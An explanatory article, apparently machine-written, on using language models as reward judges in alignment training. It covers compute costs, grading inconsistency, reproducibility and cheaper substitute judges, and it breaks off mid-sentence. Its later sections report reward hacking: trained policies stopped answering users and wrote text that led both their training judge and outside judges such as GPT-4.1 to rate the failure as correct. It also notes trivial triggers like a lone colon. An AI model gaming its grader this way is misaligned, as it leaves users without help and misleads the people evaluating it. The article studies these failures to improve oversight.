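# Language models as graders of alignment data: cost, inconsistency and reproducibility

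## How a language model's verdict becomes a training reward

Large language models (LLMs) are trained in two broad stages. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text from a huge body of writing. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, answer usefully and refuse dangerous requests, which requires a signal that separates better answers from worse ones. At first, people supplied that signal by reading pairs of answers and marking the one they preferred. Developers now often use a second language model instead, called the judge or "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge receives a prompt and one or more answers, and returns a score, a label or a choice between two answers. The training procedure converts this output into a number called the reward, and adjusts the model being trained, called the policy, to increase it.

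Alignment data consists of the prompts and answers that teach a policy to follow instructions and behave safely. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the feedback in this data into human and AI feedback, and describes AI feedback as attractive for its scale and low cost. In safety data, a label decides whether training reinforces a refusal or a substantive answer to a sensitive request (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*). A labeller who mistakes a chemistry student's question for a request to make something dangerous pushes the policy towards refusing chemistry students, while the opposite mistake pushes it towards helping someone who intends harm.

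### Before training and during it

A judge can score answers before training starts. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) aimed to train a policy to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. The policy wrote five candidate answers to each prompt in a stored set of jailbreaks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Candidates whose scores differed by more than 0.5 became pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The policy was then trained on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The judge has no part in this training. Ordinary DPO uses only the order of the two answers, not the size of the score gap. Training went through the pairs three times, so a wrong label would have pushed the policy in the wrong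 direction each time, but the labels are stored in a file, where someone can find and correct errors.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, called rollouts, as it trains, and the judge grades each one immediately. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) first used a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to score stored answers, which produced about 164,000 examples for fine-tuning smaller judges. The smaller judges then graded eight rollouts per prompt in runs of up to 1,200 training steps. Because every rollout needs its own grade, a judge that reasons at length can use at least as much computing power as the policy.

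Instruction following is one example. In many chat systems, the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing rules, can conflict with the user prompt. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo et al., 2026) trains policies to obey the system prompt and, within that limit, to serve the user. In one of its examples, the system prompt casts the model as a supportive sixth-grade teacher who may not give answers and must always reply with a question. When the user asks for the eight parts of speech, a plain list would satisfy the request but break the operator's rules.

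A single score would not separate the two demands, so the team queries its judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, twice per rollout. In the first query, the judge considers only compliance with the system prompt. It extracts up to three clear and important requirements, starts from 1.00 and subtracts for violations, typically 0.50 for a major one and 0.10 for a minor one. In the second query, the judge ignores the system prompt and scores utility as the average of four marks, for correctness, completeness, actionability and clarity. The plain list should get about 0.50 for compliance and close to 1.00 for utility. A reply that only asks which parts of speech the student remembers should get full marks for compliance and a low score for utility. Training combines the two scores. The weight on compliance grows while the running average of the compliance score is below 0.7 and shrinks once it is above.

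### Judges, scalar reward models and fixed rules

A judge writes its verdict as text. A scalar reward model does the same job without writing anything: it takes a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. Developers usually fit it to pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that answer *a* beats answer *b* to

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

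where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two numbers. Equal numbers mean even odds, and a lead of two points means a probability of 88%. A rule-based check needs no model at all. It is a program that counts words, runs unit tests on code or compares a final answer with a key.

*RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes off-the-shelf models prompted to grade from "generative reward models", which developers have trained to write judgments. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, puts both in one class because both produce text. Below, "judge" refers to either kind, and a "reasoning judge" is one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

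Rule-based checks take little compute and return the same result every time, but they still make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that a string-matching program may reject "0.5" because its key has "1/2". It also cites an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers, whose acceptance rates for mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

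Judges and scalar reward models can both take answers singly or in pairs. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) treats the type of grader and the number of answers it takes as independent choices. A Bradley–Terry model, for instance, learns from pairs but scores one answer at a time. Paired training data is easier to collect because both people and models can rank two answers more easily than they can score one. The RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and may well be wrong.

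A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it receives the two answers. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time and so avoids this problem, which is why *J1* (2025) describes pointwise judges as inherently consistent, although they can still give the same answer a 6 on one run and a 7 on another. The number of pairwise comparisons also grows with the square of the group size, and eight rollouts make 28 pairs. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tries picking one rollout at random as a pivot and comparing the rest with it, which reduces the 28 comparisons to seven.

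For this reason, Liu and colleagues mostly chose scores, using whole numbers from 0 to 9. Whole numbers produce many ties, so in training the researchers replaced the judge's single number with its expected score, $s = \sum_x x\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to score $x$. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to both 6 and 7, the expected score is 6.5.

### Why developers use judges at all

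A program can't check much of what people want from an answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder, two examples from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*. Even when a requirement is explicit, as with the teacher who may not give answers, a fixed rule won't work because every system prompt has different requirements. A scalar reward model could in principle learn to grade them, but Chen and colleagues argue that it would need a prohibitively large and costly set of preference examples. A language model acting as a judge can instead read the requirement in the prompt.

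Hu and colleagues defend using GPT-4o instead of human annotators because it is cheaper, scales better and is more consistent. They also cite earlier work that found about 80% agreement between GPT-4o and human graders on safety. The first two reasons are hard to dispute, but their own robustness test supports the third less strongly than they suggest. When they paraphrased the judge's instructions, the correlation between the new and old scores was 0.91 for the final response alone, 0.67 for the full answer and 0.58 for the reasoning part. They take these figures as evidence of consistent behaviour, but the full-answer score decides which pairs enter the dataset, and a correlation of 0.67 means that the old scores account for less than half of the variance in the new ones. The reasoning score, which had the lowest correlation, helps to set how heavily training weighs each part of the answer.

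Human labels are not a very high standard, though. Yeh and colleagues re-examined part of Anthropic-HH, a popular set of human preferences, and found six sources of unreliability. These ranged from plain mistakes to pairs in which both answers were harmful and the original annotators had to pick one because they had no option to reject both. When the team's own annotators disagreed, the most common reason (37% of the disagreement) was that they saw the same flaw but differed over how much it mattered.

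### From a score to an advantage

In reinforcement learning the score does not act on the policy directly. Most of the experiments here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the procedure converts each answer's score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage's size. An answer with an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the policy update.

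Suppose four answers deserve scores of 6, 6, 7 and 7. The mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. If the judge mistakenly gives the second answer an 8, the mean rises to 7 and the standard deviation to about 0.71.

| Answer | Deserved score | Advantage | Score with one misgrade | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1 | 6 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 8 | +1.41 |
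| 3 | 7 | +1 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 7 | 0 |

The misgrade reverses the signal on the second answer and erases the signal on the third and fourth, the two best of the group. It also increases the penalty on the first by 41%. The judge graded three of the four correctly, and none of the four gets the advantage it should have had. (The standard deviation here divides by the number of answers, as in the algorithm of Chen and colleagues. Dividing by one less would shrink all the advantages by 13% and change nothing else.)

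Under this formula, a uniformly strict judge does no harm, because subtracting the same amount from every score, or scaling every score by the same factor, leaves the advantages unchanged. But uniform strictness can change whether a policy passes an absolute threshold. When Chen and colleagues had several models grade the same trained policy, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave it an average compliance score of 0.711 and Claude gave it 0.489, so the policy passes the 0.7 threshold by DeepSeek-V3.2's scores but falls well short by Claude's.

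The other consequence is that dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large advantage. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. But if four equally good answers deserve a 7 and the judge gives one of them 7.1, that answer's advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, just as if the judge had given it an 8. Expected scores rarely tie, so such small differences are common. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division, so the same 0.1-point error would yield an advantage of only 0.075.

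### Random error, systematic error and agreement

Over a whole training run, whether a grader's errors follow a pattern matters more than any single error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors for graders that return 0 or 1. An error is random if, given the true verdict, its probability does not depend on the prompt or the answer. It is systematic if its probability depends on either, for example when the grader accepts any answer that contains a certain keyword.

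If the answer that got an 8 instead of a 6 was misgraded by chance, the next misgrade will fall on an answer that has nothing in common with it, and over many groups the effects on the policy largely cancel. If the judge gave the 8 because the answer opened with "Certainly!", every such mistake pushes the policy in the same direction, and it will write the opener more often. The error rate then rises during training, whereas the rate of a random error stays the same. An error rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end.

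A judge gives a false positive when it favours a bad answer and a false negative when it marks down a good one. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable only if it is systematic and the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Their survey mentions judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. A policy that finds such a trigger raises its measured reward without doing the task. This is reward hacking, and it can do anything from stalling the training run to ruining the policy. There are many systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit. For example, if a judge misreads a prompt and adds a point to every answer to it, subtracting the group's mean score cancels the extra point.

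A low average failure rate can make a systematic failure look like random noise. Lyu and Rahmani had a language model classify 200 prompts and got usable output for 192, a failure rate of 4%. All eight failures were among the 22 prompts that asked for harmful material about self-harm, where the model refused or offered support instead of filling in the form.

Often there is no answer key, so researchers measure agreement between graders instead. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each grader kept its own mix of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. It can handle numerical scores, counting a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 6 against a 2. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level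 agreement. Liu and colleagues use alpha to compare their small judges with the large one.

In Lyu and Rahmani's classification test, the model matched the majority view of six human raters on 78.6% of prompts for topic and 78.5% for whether the prompt had an educational framing. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72 for topic and only 0.48 for framing. Topic has ten possible values and framing has two, and the kappas imply that chance would have given about 24% agreement on topic and 58% on framing. Neither statistic shows whether the remaining disagreements are random or systematic.

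### Three meanings of "reproducible"

In the narrowest sense, reproducibility means that the same judge returns the same verdict when it receives the same question twice. Language models normally choose each word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Verdicts can change even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable word, and Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and the order depends on how many requests the hardware processes together and how many chips share the model. When two words are almost equally probable, those digits can determine which one the model chooses. The judge prompts of Chen and colleagues include an instruction to be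 deterministic, but this changes neither the temperature nor the rounding. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed on an identical rerun.

Reproducibility can also mean that a dataset regraded next week or next year gets the same labels, but the judge may change in the meantime. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge regraded 150 answers after one day. Of the 75 answers it had first labelled "endorse", 24 lost the label, and none of the other 75 gained it. Random variation between runs would probably move some answers each way, so this looks more like a change in the system. The researchers had changed nothing on their side, but they had not yet pinned the version of the client software they used to call the judge.

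In Lyu and Rahmani's method, the language model only fills in a form about each prompt and answer (the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, whether the answer is a refusal), and eight written rules turn the form into a verdict. The forms are stored, so anyone who has them can recompute all 465 training labels without calling a model. The labels still depend partly on which model fills in the forms. When GLM-4.5-Air supplied the entries about the prompts, 409 labels stayed the same, 46 reversed and 10 disappeared.

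In the strictest sense, reproducibility means that a repeated training run produces the same policy. Hu, Huang and colleagues warn in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, documentation for the training library verl, that two runs with identical settings can produce different reward curves. Their fix makes the reward model grade one request at a time, which severely reduces speed, and they recommend it only for debugging, testing and research. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two independent runs on Qwen3-8B with identical curves.

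Most researchers check only whether runs with different random seeds give similar results. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a computer screen, the three seeds ended within 0.9 percentage points of each other on every test. In *Why2Speak* (2026), however, three runs with the same objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a researcher with only one run could have reported a positive or a negative effect.

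The judge's effect on this last kind of reproducibility depends on whether it grades before or during training. Anyone can repeat training on stored labels, even after the judge is no longer available. When the judge grades during training, however, one changed score alters an advantage and therefore the policy, so every later rollout comes from a slightly different model.

A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the most consistent judge was Qwen 3 8B, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. It was also among the judges most affected by the order of the two answers, and it had the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench, a test of judges. Taking the majority of five verdicts from such a judge would correct few of its mistakes, because it would usually repeat them.

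## What a judge adds to the cost of a training run

A judge that grades rollouts during training has to score them as fast as the policy produces them, which takes a lot of hardware. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University described their training runs in enough detail to calculate how much. To find out whether a reasoning judge leads to a better policy than a judge that gives its score immediately, they trained both kinds of judge and then trained policies with each.

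The smaller judges learned from the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b. The same model was the reference judge that graded the policies, so a "good" policy in this study is one it rates highly. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but the reasoning judges stopped at 8 billion because larger ones cost too much to train and run. The team used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 prompts from Tülu 3, an open collection of post-training data.

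### The bill for one run

The policy ran on four servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, and the reasoning judge ran on four more of the same kind. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step. The 64 GPUs therefore used about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them (3,840) for grading.

These are hours of reserved hardware, and some of them were probably idle. The judge's GPUs are mostly idle while the policy updates its weights, and the policy cannot update until the judge has finished grading. Reserved hours are still the right figure for a budget, because a developer pays for idle GPUs too.

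A single verdict takes little GPU time. The team used a batch size of 1,024 with eight rollouts per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, as it normally does in the training library verl, the run needed 9.8 million verdicts at 1.4 seconds of one GPU's time each. If it counts rollouts, the run needed about 1.2 million verdicts at 11 seconds each.

The team also had to train the judge. A reasoning judge first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, over two or three passes through the data that each took eight GPUs about ten hours. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs, at about 20 hours per 100 steps, and the best judges came after 100 to 200 steps. The two stages together took 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, or 10% to 20% of one policy run, and the same judge can be used for many runs. A non-reasoning judge needed only one or two passes of the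 first stage, or 80 to 160 GPU-hours. Neither figure includes the compute gpt-oss-120b used to grade every training example.

Most of the cost of training the reasoning judge went to the reinforcement learning stage, which mainly reduced the number of malformed verdicts. Before this stage, 5% to 10% of verdicts were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself and never stopped. Afterwards, fewer than 1% were. GRPO compares the rollouts in a group with one another, so one malformed verdict can affect the whole group. If malformed verdicts occur independently, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one when the rate is 5%, compared with 57% when it is 10% and 8% when it is 1%.

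### Scores or pairs

All of this assumes that the judge scores each answer separately. A judge that compares answers in pairs needs $n(n-1)/2$ verdicts for a group of $n$, if it compares every pair once:

| Rollouts per prompt | Scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 |

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues set each rollout's reward to the share of the other seven rollouts that it beat. They found that training took about six times as long on the same hardware.

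Judging 28 pairs instead of assigning eight scores explains only a factor of 3.5. Part of the rest must come from the judge reading two answers at a time instead of one. The team may also have run each comparison in both orders. Their reward formula treats "A against B" and "B against A" as separate verdicts, which would make 56 comparisons, or seven times the number of scores. Running both orders also offsets a judge's bias toward whichever answer comes first.

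At six times the duration, a run of 1,200 steps would occupy the 64 GPUs for a month and use about 46,000 GPU-hours. The policy would do no more work per step than before, so its half of the GPUs would be idle for most of that month while the judge finished its comparisons. Moving some of these GPUs to the judge would shorten the run but not reduce the number of comparisons. The team tried pairwise training with only one policy and one size of judge, citing the computing cost.

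### What longer verdicts bought

The cost of judging also scales with the length of each verdict. The reference judge has three settings for how much it reasons, and the team trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning from each setting. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Agreement with the reference judge is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

| Reasoning effort | Tokens of reasoning per verdict | Agreement |
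|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Going from low to medium effort added 157 tokens and 6.1 points. Going from medium to high added 781 tokens but only 3.4 points, about a ninth as much per extra token. Part of the first gain may come from a larger training set. The team discarded training examples on which the reference judge's verdict differed from its high-effort verdict, which left the low-effort judge with 125,000 examples and the other two with about 165,000.

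By this measure, reasoning seems to improve agreement too little for the computation it takes. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters, which writes only a score, reached an agreement of 87.8 after fine-tuning. The team then gave it rubrics, lists of grading criteria that the reference judge had written for each prompt, and agreement rose to 89.7, slightly above the 8-billion-parameter judge at high effort. Rubrics also add little computation, because one rubric serves all the rollouts for its prompt.

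Agreement on a fixed set of answers turned out to be a bad guide to what happens in training, though.

### What the policies learned

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking, at all four judge sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. With a larger judge, the reference scores generally peaked higher and fell later, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would get some benefit from the extra size. But the training judge's scores can't be used to find that peak, because they keep rising after it.

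Two cheap remedies also failed to prevent the hacking. One was the rubrics that had raised agreement to 89.7, and the other was a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The team tried four strengths of the penalty with the largest non-reasoning judge, and the reference judge's scores for the policy fell each time.

By contrast, policies trained with the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving in the reference judge's scores. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then became much faster. At six minutes per step, the fast phase began after 70 to 100 hours of training, so a run half as long would have missed it.

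The judge's training mattered as much as its ability to reason. Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating the reference judge's reasoning, led to the same reward hacking as non-reasoning judges. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way had an agreement of 85.99. The 4-billion-parameter judge that did imitate the reference judge had almost the same agreement, 85.94, but its policies scored highly, so agreement would not have helped a developer choose between the two.

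Policies trained with the low-effort judge hacked the reward more severely than those trained with the medium-effort judge, and on average neither group performed as well as policies trained with the high-effort judge. The last 781 tokens added little agreement but made a clear difference in training. The judge also had to be large enough. Policies trained with a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters peaked higher and declined less than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, but they still declined.

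The team then read 100 outputs from the most successful policy and found the same strategy throughout. The policy had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that led the judge to treat this failure as correct behaviour. The text worked on the reference judge as well as on the small judge used to train the policy, so the policy had found an exploitable false positive that the two judges shared.

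The judge's instructions already said to check whether an answer was written to win a high score and, if so, to rate it very poor. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times and added rules aimed at this specific pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still did not detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. On its creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and not far below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), both much stronger models. On the harder set, mostly software and mathematics problems, it scored 39.1%. Training with the pairwise judge took six times as long and produced a policy that was better at deceiving GPT-4.1. That policy scored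 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder set, and it also relied on text that misled the judge. The pairwise judge was twice the size of the other one, so the format may not explain all of the improvement. The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not do as well on the benchmark.

The extra computing power made the reasoning judges match the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, more closely, including the weakness in its grading. The reasoning judges met the study's criterion because the policy trained with them scored highly with gpt-oss-120b. But that policy failed to give useful answers, and it cost more to train than the policies trained with non-reasoning judges.

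The checks that exposed these failures required far less grading than training did. The team had the reference judge grade each policy on 1,000 held-out prompts, which is fewer verdicts than the training judge gave in a single step. This revealed the hacking with non-reasoning judges. It could not reveal the hacking with reasoning judges, because those policies fooled the reference judge, so the researchers had to read the answers themselves.

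### Overheads in other training runs

Liu and colleagues did not train a policy without a judge, so their figures show the judge's share of the hardware but not how much it slowed the run. Two other teams made that comparison. Both trained models on question answering rather than alignment data, but the judge has the same place in the training loop.

*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CRAFT, a method for training models to answer questions from a set of documents and show which documents support each step. Rule-based checks grade the format, the citations and the final answer. A judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grades the reasoning with up to four yes-or-no checks, such as whether the cited documents support the claims. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took 110.5 seconds per step without the judge and 135.5 seconds with it, an increase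 of 22.6%. Over 312 steps, the total rose from 9.58 to 11.74 hours.

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents CW-GRPO, a method for training models that search for information over several rounds before answering. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the answer key. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, marks each round for whether it found something new and relevant and whether the reasoning was sound. CW-GRPO uses these marks to select which rounds of a successful search to reinforce. Adding the judge increased training time by 33%, from 8.8 hours to 11.7 hours.

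Both percentages leave out the judge's own hardware. CW-GRPO used four GPUs without the judge and five with it, so the comparison is between 35.2 and 58.5 GPU-hours, an increase of 66%. In CRAFT the gap is much wider. The policy used four of a server's eight GPUs and the judge used the other four. A run without the judge needs only the first four, or 38.3 GPU-hours, against 93.9 with the judge. The increase is then 145% instead of 22.6%. (A developer who has to rent the whole server in any case would pay only the 22.6%.)

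The next table compares the runs by the judge's share of total GPU-hours. It includes a fourth run, from *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to suggest approaches to mathematics problems for a larger model to try. The larger model was also the judge, because a separate judge of similar quality would have needed its own GPUs.

| Run | GPUs for policy + judge | Reported cost of judging | Judge's share of GPU-hours |
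|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 32 + 32 | half of the hardware | 50% |
| CRAFT | 4 + 4 | 22.6% more time | 59% |
| CW-GRPO | 4 + 1 | 33% more time | 40% |
| Labiad and colleagues | shared | 85 of 413 seconds per step | 21% |

CRAFT reports a smaller increase in time than CW-GRPO, but its judge takes the largest share of the GPU-hours. The 50% figure for the Meta and Yale run is a minimum because it excludes any time the policy's GPUs spent waiting for verdicts.

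The judge in CRAFT raised the rate of exactly correct answers by 1.75 percentage points on average, with gains on all three test sets and with all four answer formats that used it. In CW-GRPO, the judge raised the larger policy's overall score from 29.9% to 31.4%. A fixed rule compares the answers with a key, so these gains do not depend on the judge's opinion. But both teams matched the runs with and without a judge by number of steps, not GPU-hours, so neither experiment shows whether the judge was a better use of the hardware than longer training or larger groups would have been.

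### Why the figures differ

The size of the judge matters in two ways. All of its parameters have to fit in memory, which sets the minimum number of GPUs. The work per token depends on how many parameters the model uses for that token. Labiad and colleagues cite the standard estimate for a model that uses all of them,

$$\text{operations} \approx 2N(\ell_{\text{in}} + \ell_{\text{out}})$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and the two lengths are the tokens read and written. But gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a small part of itself for each token: 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters. By this estimate it does less work per token than an ordinary judge of 8 billion parameters, and it fits on one H100, a newer and faster GPU than the A100. This is how Wang and colleagues could run the model that served as the reference judge at Meta and Yale on a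 single extra GPU. They also had far fewer answers to grade, with 128 rollouts per step for 200 steps.

The effect of verdict length is easiest to see in the mathematics run, where the same 32-billion-parameter model both answered and judged. Each problem in a batch required 1,024 answers and 1,024 verdicts. Writing the answers took about 300 seconds per step, and judging them took about 85. Answers were about 820 tokens long, while the judge only had to decide whether each final answer matched the known solution. If the judge had written 982 tokens of reasoning for each answer, judging would probably have taken longer than answering.

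The formula counts tokens read and tokens written equally, so it understates how much time reasoning adds. If the prompt and answer total 1,000 tokens, going from 43 to 982 tokens of reasoning increases the number of operations by only 90%. The time increases by much more, because a model processes all of its input at once but writes its output one token at a time.

The judge's total cost is proportional to the number of calls per rollout. Liu and colleagues made one call per rollout, while Chen and colleagues made two in *HIPO*. CW-GRPO needs a verdict for every search round, and a search can last up to ten rounds. But it uses the verdicts only when the search ended in a correct answer, so an exact-match check can be run first to avoid judging searches that ended in wrong answers. Taking a majority vote over five calls per question would multiply the number of calls by five, and sending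 some of the answers to a smaller grader would reduce the average cost per call.

A judge adds less time to a training run if it runs alongside other work. In CRAFT, a single verdict took 5 to 7 seconds and each step produced 512 answers, so grading them one at a time would have taken between 43 minutes and an hour. The judge graded many answers in parallel, and much of its work overlapped with the policy's, so it added only 25 seconds to each step.

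*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of overlap for models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Its judge first summarises each action and then reaches a verdict on the whole attempt. Writing the summaries during the attempt, while the computer was carrying out the next actions, reduced the overhead per round of interaction to 7.9 seconds, from 18.3 seconds when the judge started only after the attempt was over. A judge of ordinary chat answers has fewer opportunities for overlap because it cannot grade an answer until the policy has finished it, but it can start grading short answers while the policy is still writing long ones.

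Running the judge alongside training hides the time spent waiting for scores, but the judge still has to do the grading. CRAFT also tests a version in which the policy writes its answers, the judge scores them, and the policy then trains on the ones that pass. This took about 8 hours, almost 4 hours less than training with the judge in the loop. Judging added 5 hours and 50 minutes to that total because the policy was idle while the judge ran.

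## Replacing a large judge with smaller reward models

A developer can also reduce the compute needed for judging by training a much smaller model to copy the large judge's verdicts. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, replaced a judge of 32 billion parameters with eight classifiers of about 400 million each. A training run then took 48 GPU-hours instead of 240, and the policy's average accuracy on its main tests fell by half a percentage point.

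The task was claim verification, not safety or instruction following. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, receives a claim and a document. It writes a series of questions about the claim, answers each one from the document, and ends with a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". Seven rewards are added together to grade this text. Rule-based checks cover the format, the number of questions and whether the final verdict matches the known label, and an embedding model penalises questions that repeat each other. The other three rewards come from the judge, Qwen3-32B:

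- For coverage, the judge sees only the policy's answers, without the document, and tries to reach the correct verdict from them.
- For necessity, the judge tries again with one answer removed at a time, which shows whether each question contributed anything.
- For quality, the judge checks whether the document answers each question, whether the question asks only one thing, and whether the policy's answer is faithful to the document.

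A rollout with three questions needs about 13 judge calls: one for coverage, three for necessity and nine for quality. The run had 5,464 steps of 16 rollouts each, so at three questions per rollout it needed about 1.1 million calls.

### Eight small judges

The team trained eight small judges, using the many verdicts it already had from the 32-billion-parameter judge as labels. The small judges are built on ModernBERT-large, a model that reads text but does not write any. Five each check one part of the "asks only one thing" test. The other three check whether the document answers the question, whether the answer is faithful, and what verdict the answers support. The team trained each one on 1,200 to 250,000 labelled examples, and training all eight took about 24 hours on one H100 GPU. The team then froze them and trained the policy with the same data and settings as before.

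| | Large judge | Small judges |
|---|---|---|
| H100 GPUs | 2 | 1 |
| Duration | 120 hours | 48 hours |
| GPU-hours | 240 | 48 |
| Accuracy, nine in-domain test sets | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy, CoverBench | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| Accuracy, LLM-AggreFact | 77.0% | 76.4% |

With the small judges, a single GPU did all the training and grading in 48 hours. The GPU that trained the policy in the original run therefore probably spent at least 72 of its 120 hours waiting for the large judge's grades.

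Over $K$ training runs, the large judge uses $240K$ GPU-hours and the small judges use $24 + 48K$. The small judges use 70% less for one run (72 GPU-hours against 240) and 79% less for ten (504 against 2,400), and the reduction is always below 80%. These totals leave out the GPU-hours the large judge uses to produce the labels. If a developer had to do the first of the $K$ runs entirely with the large judge, the total would be $216 + 48K$, which is still lower than the large judge's total from the second run on.

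### How much accuracy the small judges kept

Training with the large judge raised Qwen2.5-7B's in-domain accuracy by 2.6 points from 83.7%, and training with the small judges raised it by 2.1 points, about four-fifths as much. Roy Dipta and colleagues point out that the small judges preserve about 99% of the in-domain accuracy, but that figure includes the accuracy the model had before training. On the other two test sets, the untrained model averaged 68.5% when prompted to reason step by step. Training raised this to 69.8% with the large judge but only to 68.7% with the small ones, which preserved almost none of the improvement. The team did only one run with each kind of judge and treats a difference of 0.4 points on LLM-AggreFact as noise, so much of the gap between the judges could be due to chance, and the true gap could also be larger.

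The in-domain result is also a weak test of the judges. In-domain accuracy fell by only 0.1 points when the team removed either the coverage reward or the necessity reward, and by 0.7 when they removed the quality reward. The policy evidently could learn most of what it needed from the known labels. The judges mattered more on the other two test sets, where removing the necessity reward lowered accuracy by 4.8 points and removing the coverage reward lowered it by 3.9. Accuracy there was only about one point lower with the small judges, so they must have reproduced most of what these rewards contribute.

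Alignment data usually has no known labels, so the policy's reward would depend entirely on the small judges. These judges also give their verdicts without reasoning, and every policy that Liu and colleagues trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. The reduction in GPU-hours would probably carry over to safety training, but there is no good reason to assume that the loss of accuracy would stay small.

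### Sending only unfamiliar pairs to the judge

A developer can also use the large judge only where the small model is likely to be wrong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, with an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model as the small model and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, as the judge.

Their scalar model reads a prompt with two answers and outputs one number, which is positive if the first answer is better. The team chose pairs because single scores are hard to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences, so two reward models can give an answer very different scores and still agree on every comparison. The difference between two answers' scores does not have this ambiguity.

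To estimate uncertainty, the team measures how far a new pair is from the pairs in the training data:

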